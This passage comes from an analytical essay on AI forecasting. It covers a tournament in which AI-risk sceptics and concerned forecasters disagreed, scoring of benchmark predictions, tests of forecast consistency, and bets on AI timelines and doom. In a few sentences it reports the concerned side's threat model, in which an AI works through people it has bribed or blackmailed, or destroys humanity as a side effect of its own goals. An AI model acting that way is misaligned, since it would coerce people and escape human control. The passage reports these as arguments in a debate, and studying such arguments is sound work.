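(The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because each figure is a separate median.) Over the whole thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances of a bad outcome, but the concerned participants put most of theirs before 2100 and the sceptics put most of theirs later. The wider list also narrowed the gap between the groups, because it combines extinction with milder harms, on which their forecasts were closer. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 2%. For an AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the median sceptic gave 0.02% and the median concerned participant gave 12%, a 600-fold difference that is not visible in the wider list.

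Much of that difference came from disagreement about what goals an advanced AI would have. Sceptics argued that it could have any number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One pointed out that nobody has ever tried to kill every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants replied that an AI could destroy people without hating them, as a side effect of using the planet's resources for something else.

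### Worldviews, friends and long arguments

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason, and would have done so on other subjects too. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, given that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

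A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi described how each side turned its starting point into a probability. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. With four such steps, each 20% likely given the ones before, the risk is 0.16%. Concerned forecasters list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With three of these, each 93% likely, the chance of survival is 80% and the risk is 20%. These illustrative inputs give results close to the two groups' final medians, and no single input looks unreasonable. The groups could argue about each step for weeks without noticing that most of the gap comes from what they chose to list.

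The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. An in-principle solution to alignment would cut the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%, but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics wanted evidence that an AI had done something dangerous. When asked how they would respond if three out of five well-known alignment researchers halved their forecasts, seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

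It is hard to say whether the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments or the people who make them. Most sceptics were superforecasters, practised on questions that usually resolve within two years, while the concerned participants came from AI safety and related circles. The two groups therefore differed in training, colleagues and style of reasoning. The Institute also noticed differences in temperament, with sceptics spending longer on each question and being more likely to meet deadlines. It suggests checking whether the same division appears in other debates. If sceptics also reject long arguments about subjects on which they have no allegiance, their distrust of such arguments is probably the cause.

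Lack of time looks like a weaker explanation after a median of 80 hours, but the way the researchers chose the sceptics makes it hard to dismiss. The sceptic group excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go above 1%, so the study began with people who had already resisted four months of argument. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, and another admitted to working "completely outside of my area of expertise" on a technical question. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if undecided people took part, or if AI researchers argued with each other.

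### When opponents can run an experiment

Social scientists have mostly used adversarial collaborations to design and run studies together, which gives them new data to argue about. Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but become a little more open. No one thought the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed position enough.

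The scholars still thought the projects had been worthwhile. Most rated the resulting work above their other research, and none rated it below. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. They usually gained a better idea of when each theory holds. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not justified a complete change, since both sides had typically been exaggerating.

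These reports are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that was published or close to publication. People are also unreliable judges of how far their views have moved. In the AI study, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and five sceptics raised theirs, so half of the 22 could truthfully have said they had moved towards the other side. Yet the group medians moved only 3% and 5% of the distance between the groups. Scholars may converge just as little even if a third of them report changing their minds.

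The AI forecasters were also at a disadvantage because they could not test their forecasts for 2100 by experiment. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that the participants started from different priors and received little new evidence from talking and reading comments. If so, a small change was to be expected. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on another careful person's forecast being hardly any evidence at all, which Aumann and the defenders of equal weight deny.

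### From risk to timelines

The study's closest question to a timelines forecast was about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 11.2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 15%, so the two groups did not overlap.

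This makes the agreement on powerful AI by 2100 less reassuring. Two people can both put the chance at about 90% even if one expects it in the 2030s and the other in the 2080s. The sceptics' answers are consistent with a late arrival, but also with an earlier arrival followed by decades in which AI adds little to growth. A debate about timelines would have to ask both when powerful AI will arrive and when it will start to add substantially to growth.

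Many of the arguments would be the same. Sceptics said that AI needs new conceptual breakthroughs, that technical projects overrun, that robots lag behind software and that people adopt new tools slowly. The concerned participants thought developers could reach human-level AI by extending existing methods, and that it would then speed up its own development. They also thought it would not need robots, since it could act through computers or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. One concerned participant named the time needed to fit AI into the economy as the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point.

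Ten of the 22 participants thought a year of 15% growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very capable AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Settling a dispute about timelines would therefore not settle the one about risk, and people who agree about risk may still expect different dates.

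Timelines may be easier to argue about than the risk of catastrophe, because a sceptic who gives transformative AI by 2040 a 10% chance has more room to move than one who gives catastrophe 0.1%, and because revenue or benchmark results can show within a year or two whose expectations were closer. Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo have all revised their dates by years, but they mostly credited events rather than argument. So did the *AI 2027* camp when it changed its dates before the joint statement in Asterisk, and half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023. To find out whether argument adds anything, researchers would need to give a second group the same news and questions but no opponents.

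## Judging forecasters by short-term accuracy and by consistency

The participants in the 2022 tournament did not persuade each other, but by mid-2025 some of their short-term forecasts could be checked. If one side had done clearly better on these, outsiders would have had a reason to trust its long-term forecasts too. Other tests can be applied before any outcome is known, by checking whether a forecaster's predictions change too much or contradict each other.

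### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores published in September 2025 for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. These questions covered AI, green energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

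The participants had some skill, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or to extend the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

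The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This could mean that skill at short-term questions doesn't carry over to long-term ones. But a score from 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Much of the score also came from subjects other than AI, such as the growth of carbon capture, and accuracy on those is weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

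### Four surprises about AI

The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
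| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.2% | 0.003% | 65 |

If the four results were independent, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But independence would also mean that superforecasters gave the four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 (last row), which they can hardly have believed. A language model that improves at one kind of reasoning usually improves at others, so anyone who had learned the MATH result in advance would have raised their other three forecasts.

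Suppose instead that all four results depended only on whether AI progress would be fast, and that experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters 10%. The ratio would then be 2.5, no matter how many benchmarks confirmed that progress was fast. The right ratio is between 2.5 and 65, and probably closer to 2.5 because the three benchmarks are so similar.

Even that may give the experts too much credit, because they assigned these outcomes an average probability of less than 25%. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups predicted at least 30 times the true amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the experts' figure was almost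 double the superforecasters'. Perhaps specialists expect a lot from their own technology, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly.

Older forecasts show a similar mixture. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications. The research group Rethink Priorities scored the forecasts of near-term milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. It warned that accuracy on those milestones might be weak evidence of accuracy on the longer-term questions.

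The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The superforecasters could therefore be right about this for years and get almost no credit for it.

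### Good benchmark forecasts and bad timelines

A forecaster may predict benchmarks well and still be wrong about when transformative AI will arrive, because the timeline also depends on what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the group that ran the survey, compares 421 people's forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the survey tested the sort of view behind *AI 2027*.

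| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

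The respondents did well on benchmarks, but their scores did not show whose timelines were better. Those who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a difference this large would still appear about 39% of the time. The later group also included few real sceptics, since 90% of all respondents expected these machines by 2040.

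According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagree about timelines largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Revenue might be better evidence than benchmarks, because customers pay for useful work. The survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure. The higher revenue is evidence against the view that AI would remain impressive but useless, though most people who held that view had not taken the survey.

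*AI 2027* is another example. Its timeline model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. In May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that reliability, which is 3.6 doublings from the starting point. Those doublings would take 16 months at the model's constant doubling time and 14 months on its superexponential curve. They took 13 months, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

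This is a good result for the model's basic trend, though METR revised its tasks in between, so a difference of a month or two is not meaningful. But it hardly distinguishes between the two curves, which diverge widely only at much longer horizons. The version with Jurkovic's inputs was clearly too fast, since it required a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026, about 80 times what METR reported in May. The scenario's main event, a superhuman coder in 2027, is not yet due.

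### A standing panel of experts

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Many questions require forecasts for several years, such as 2026, 2030 and 2040, so researchers can find out who was right about 2026 and then see what those people expect for 2040.

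*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if a perfect ranking of the panelists showed which one to believe, someone who relied on that expert alone would typically still face about half of the original variation.

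AI has already overtaken one forecast by a panel of experts and come close to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a benchmark of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This apparent five-year error rests on very few problems, because the test had only 15 and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved three between them.

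In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% reliability that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, METR reported a horizon of just over 3 hours. That was below both medians, but both will be too low if the year's longest horizon exceeds that figure by 15%.

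LEAP also shows how easily a question can measure the wrong thing. To find out how fast panelists thought AI would progress, the survey asked what percentage of them would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) points out that the Institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, 23% for the average expert. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 25% even though she puts the probability of rapid progress at 0%. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. When the question is scored in 2030, panelists will do well if they predicted the panel's verdict, which may differ from how fast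 AI actually progressed.

### A date that keeps moving

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI was once January 2026, but by late October 2026 it had moved to September 2027, even though benchmark scores had risen. Part of such a drift is automatic, so it does not by itself show that the forecasters had been too optimistic about AI.

Suppose Anna's median forecast is January 2026, and the AI she is forecasting has not arrived by the end of that month. She must drop the half of her probability that lay before that date, so her new median is her old 75th percentile. If that was September 2027, her median moves by 20 months without her having learned anything else. She may also have underestimated progress on benchmarks. People would then disagree about whether she should have been more or less sceptical about AI, depending on whether they judged her only by the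 date or by the benchmarks.

### Who may claim a record

Some of the best-known people in the timelines dispute have few scored forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said that AGI would probably come well before 2050. In 2022, after the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2052 to about 2035, he claimed that it had moved towards his view. A critic objected that Yudkowsky had published no probability distribution and made no forecasts on the site, so nobody could compare his accuracy with that of the people he was criticising.

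Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects smoother progress, had a similar complaint. Yudkowsky had written that people who reason by extending trends were surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, and by the language model GPT-3. Christiano replied that in 2013 he had extended a trend and expected a computer to beat the best players within a few years. He said he had also given at least a 25% chance, in discussions inside OpenAI, that language models would improve with size as much as they did. He admitted that strangers had no reason to be impressed by forecasts he had never published, but argued that anyone who calls a method useless should name a better one and forecast with it.

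Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had only said one Metaculus forecast was wrong, not that he was a better forecaster in general. He thinks AGI is an invention with little connection to earlier advances, so predicting those advances is poor preparation for predicting AGI. This position is coherent and fits the tournament's near-zero correlations. But it also undermines his own complaint, because if Go and GPT-3 are little evidence about AGI, failing to foresee them is a weak reason to distrust someone's timeline.

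Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one bet, about the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano estimated that the odds in Yudkowsky's favour would double if Yudkowsky won and barely change if he lost. One defender suggested a better test, which would follow 50 tasks for five years. Yudkowsky would expect progress to come in jumps and everybody to forecast the tasks badly, while Christiano would expect steadier and more predictable progress. This would test their views of AI without requiring Yudkowsky to predict each task. It would also avoid relying on leaderboards, where people who spend more time on Metaculus tend to score higher.

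### Forecasts that move too much

A forecaster who changes her mind should, on average, become more certain. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this into a test that anyone can run before the outcome is known. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

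In the earlier example, Anna gave transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance. Her crux was whether AI could complete month-long software projects, and she expected to move to 80% or 40% with equal probability once she learned the answer. Either change is 20 points, so the movement is 0.2² = 0.04. Her uncertainty is 0.24 now and will be 0.16 if she moves to 80% or 0.24 if she moves to 40%. The average is 0.20, so the expected fall is also 0.04.

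To see why this always works, let *p* be the forecast now and *p′* the next one. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next revision, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression. A forecaster who keeps swinging between 60% and 90% adds 0.09 to her movement with each swing, but her uncertainty returns to the same level after every second swing. If she does this for long enough, she is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before.

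It can take years to show that a forecaster is updating irrationally. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, the expected movement (the sum of squared changes in her forecast) is 0.25 by the time the question resolves. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's movement exceeds about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time. A swing of 20 points adds 0.04, so a forecaster could make one every month for more than four years before an observer could reject her rationality at the 5% level. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31, which would still take almost three years to exceed.

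The test is much stronger when researchers combine many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so the test seems to pick up a lasting habit. Prices in a large sports betting market did better, since their movement about equaled the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid changes.

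Running the test on timelines would require different data from what forecasters usually publish. Kokotajlo and Lifland are known for their median dates, which moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. This looks like indecision, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that no movement in an expected value is suspicious in itself if nobody knows how wide the underlying distribution is, and the same problem affects a median. A probability of an automated coder by January 2030, repeated every month, would be testable. So would a full distribution. The squared changes in its mean should add up, on average, to the fall in its variance, so a forecaster whose standard deviation is 10 years can expect a total of at most 100, or four shifts of five years each. (A forecaster who gives some probability to "never" has no mean date, and would have to use a fixed deadline.)

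LEAP has collected some suitable forecasts. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for each of ten levels of how much AI would matter by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. But the panelists were all reacting to the same nine months of news. If that news was unusually surprising, hundreds of them could have had good reason to change their forecasts a lot at the same time, so their revisions count as far fewer than 264 independent observations.

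The test also misses some errors. At exactly 50%, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the test cannot detect a forecaster who always moves from there to 75%. Someone who says 1% every month and never listens to anybody also shows no excess movement. The test also cannot show that a single forecast rising in tiny steps is irrational, because a person waiting for a possible ban on AI research might rationally raise her forecast a little every month that no ban came.

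Opposite mistakes can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who follows AI news every day might change her mind over every product announcement and then move too little when something important happened, yet her forecast could still move by about the right amount in total.

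### Answers that contradict each other

The other test is whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent. For example, the chance of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey in which panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source killing more than 10% of humanity, and then the chance of one directly caused by AI. A panelist whose second number is higher than the first has made a mistake, regardless of whether a catastrophe occurs.

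Conditional forecasts allow more demanding checks. Ben gave AI a 10% chance of completing month-long projects by the end of 2028, and in that case a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2040. He should therefore give both together 4.6%. Suppose he says 8% when someone asks about both directly, and is willing to bet at all three of his probabilities. An opponent could then make three trades with him:

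1. The opponent sells Ben a ticket for $8 that pays $100 if both things happen.
2. The opponent pays Ben $46 for a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2040, with a refund if the software milestone is missed.
3. The opponent pays Ben $4.60 for a ticket that pays $46 if AI reaches the software milestone.

If AI misses the milestone, the opponent keeps $8 − $4.60 = $3.40. If AI reaches it, the payout from the third ticket covers the price of the second, and the second pays the opponent any $100 owed on the first, so the opponent again keeps $3.40 and Ben loses that amount in every case.

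In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how badly a set of forecasts contradicts itself. They ran ten types of check on forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the contradictions with accuracy on questions that had resolved in mid-2024. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with worse contradictions also had worse Brier scores.

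| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B), as in Ben's case | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Forecasts after a yes and a no average to the present one | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

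The check that Ben failed was the best guide to accuracy on the questions from forecasting sites and among the best on the news questions. The rule that Anna and Ben used to test their crux (fourth row) was almost useless on this measure for finding accurate forecasters. People who break it still have numbers that can't all be right, but following it seems to take little knowledge of the world.

Better models may be both more accurate and more consistent, so consistency may be only a sign of general ability. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, though their combined consistency measures tracked accuracy more closely than the models' scores on MMLU did. More worryingly, when they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions on some checks, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or even more consistent on the other checks. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything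 passes several of the checks, and one who knows which check is coming can work out the last answer from the earlier ones. Researchers therefore learn most if they ask the related questions separately and without warning.

Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for people, or for forecasts decades ahead. Even good forecasters who succeed on one type of question may not succeed on another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But Alexander reports that in an earlier test by the Institute, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

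A fair test of a group's consistency needs the individual forecasts, because medians can contradict each other even when each person's answers are consistent. The AI Impacts survey's medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations seem contradictory, but they don't prove that any respondent was inconsistent.

When two people's forecasts are both consistent, the test can't show which is right. Anna's and Ben's numbers for their crux are each fully consistent, yet they are 50 points apart. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve in or before 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can find out whether contradictions predict errors years ahead as well as they did over a few months.

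## Bets and long-dated prediction markets

Suppose Anna gives transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Anna bets $30 that it will arrive by then, Ben bets $70 that it won't, and the winner takes both stakes. Anna expects to gain 0.6 × $70 − 0.4 × $30 = $30 under her forecast, and Ben expects to gain 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $70 = $20 under his. Anna's stake is 30% of the pot, so anyone who puts the probability above 30% expects to gain by taking her side, and anyone who puts it below 30% expects to gain by taking Ben's.

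A bet makes exaggeration cost money. If Anna believed 20% but said 60% to sound bold, she would expect to lose $10 at these odds. A bet also forces both sides to say exactly what would count. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill spent two days on X working out a bet on explosive growth, which three other people joined. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll posted the comparison with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a deep recession would not count. MacAskill posted a clause that keeps AI systems out of the population figure, in case statisticians start counting them as people.

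### When winnings lose their value

Moll's side put up $240,000 against $60,000, which corresponds to a 20% chance of explosive growth. That figure assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winners whether or not growth explodes. Let *m* be the value of a dollar if it does, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. At four to one, someone who gives explosive growth a probability *p* should take MacAskill's side if

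4pm > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + 4m)

The threshold is 20% when m = 1. It rises to 33% if people become so rich that an extra dollar is worth half as much to them (m = 0.5), and to 71% if it is worth a tenth as much (m = 0.1). The same threshold applies to Moll's side, so at m = 0.5 a person who gives explosive growth a 25% chance could sensibly bet against it.

The stakes rise with consumer prices, so they keep their purchasing power, but the winners may not need the money as much by then. Two other terms do more to address this problem. The bet pays out as soon as official figures show the growth, when money may still be scarce. And if MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need it more if growth is explosive than if it is ordinary.

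If AI kills everyone, *m* is zero and no odds are generous enough. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into a version of this problem when looking for a bet. Yudkowsky doubted that the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano was willing to bet that it would, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could win only once the end looked too close for four more years of growth. Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out just before the end.

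### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI beyond human control will end the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 at the start. If biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, Caplan wins and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

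To find the probability at which such a bet is fair, let *L* be the payment now, *R* the repayment in real terms, *T* the number of years between them and *r* the real interest rate. The pessimist repays only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p. A dollar due in *T* years is worth exp(−rT) today, because that sum, invested at *r*, would grow to a dollar. The two payments balance when

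L = (1 − p) R exp(−rT)

which rearranges to

p = 1 − (L/R) exp(rT)

If a borrower receives 100 now and owes 200 after 13 years, with interest at 2%, the 100 would grow by a factor of exp(0.26), or about 1.30, in that time. Dividing 1.30 by the repayment ratio of 2 gives 0.65, so *p*, the break-even probability of doom, is about 35%. Without interest, it would be 50%. The bet favours a borrower who thinks doom is likelier than 35% and a lender who thinks it is less likely.

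No one else accepted Caplan's terms until 2026, when Greg Colbourn took $250 from him and agreed to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) spells the name Colburn. The table shows how the break-even probability depends on what the money could earn elsewhere, assuming the second bet lasts three and a half years.

| Real return elsewhere | 2017 bet, 13 years | 2026 bet, 3.5 years |
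|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 16% | 42% |
| 5.3% | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | below 0% | 29% |

The first bet therefore depends almost as much on interest rates as on AI. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5% a year, since at that rate he could double his money in 13 years without betting. (The table's 5.3% is the same rate with continuous compounding.) The second bet is a better test of beliefs about doom because interest has less time to accumulate.

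The formula also assumes that the borrower will repay. If the lender expects repayment with probability *s* when the world survives, his condition becomes L = s(1 − p) R exp(−rT). With s = 80%, he gains from the 2017 terms only if he thinks the chance of doom is below 19%. A borrower who knows he will repay still needs a chance above 35%, so people whose estimates fall between those figures can't trade with anyone. The lender's doubts may be reasonable, because a pessimist who acts on his forecast will be spending his savings. Yudkowsky's terms pass the debt to his main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

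Colbourn also has a larger bet, for €10,000, with someone who thinks AI will not have killed everyone by the end of 2027. Collateral would protect the lender but remove most of the benefit to the borrower. A commenter under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* objected that a borrower who locks up twice the sum he receives would do better to spend his own money now.

Pessimists may also have cheaper ways to borrow, so the terms they accept can reflect their credit more than their forecasts. If Yudkowsky could have got a 13-year loan at a real rate of 3%, borrowing $100 would have cost him $148 in 2030, instead of $200 under Caplan's offer. Both debts disappear if the world ends, so even someone who gave doom a 90% chance should have preferred the bank. But a person who could borrow only at 10% would have owed $367 and should have preferred Caplan's offer even if he thought doom impossible. In the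 discussion of the €10,000 bet, the borrower explained that he could get loans only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%.

Caplan turns this into a challenge, saying he has never met anyone who expected AI to end the world and was borrowing massively to enjoy the time left. This is a fair point against someone nearly certain of doom within a few years. It is much weaker against someone who puts the probability at 40%, because they have a 60% chance of having to repay and would owe the bank instalments long before 2030. People who hope to prevent the catastrophe also have reasons to stay solvent. Yudkowsky wrote into the terms of his bet that he was trying to keep the world safe by exploiting Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets, so his $100 is poor evidence of how likely he thinks doom is.

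### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad

Most bets about AI avoid these problems by using milestones after which people will still be alive and need money. In February 2022, Christiano recorded a bet with Yudkowsky that staked only their reputations. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would win gold in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

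Christiano also stated in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. By the check for cruxes, a failure to win gold should have lowered the first probability only to 23.7%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a system that had solved five of the six IMO problems. OpenAI's system scored 35 points out of 42, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. But neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, and Christiano had said that a gold medal without it would change his views less.

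Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about new abilities. The US team's coach rated five of that year's problems at 25 or below on a difficulty scale and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems in the lower range. The five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. The systems' reliability did impress Epoch AI, since they submitted a single answer to each problem and made no logical slips in the five they solved.

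The result counts against Christiano's forecast, but less against his general view of AI. Before the contest, he wrote in a comment under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He had raised his estimate that same week, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most. Anyone who lets opponents choose the question will tend to bet on his worst forecast, so losing exaggerates how wrong he is overall. Christiano still conceded that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

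Their main dispute was about whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden. Christiano had warned from the start that the bet would provide little evidence about this, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate. They had looked for questions that would test it better, but could not find one they clearly disagreed about. When the result came in, one reader admitted losing track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

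### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022 someone claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- A company trains a model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion.
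- AI scores above 90% on MATH.
- AI scores above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test.
- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

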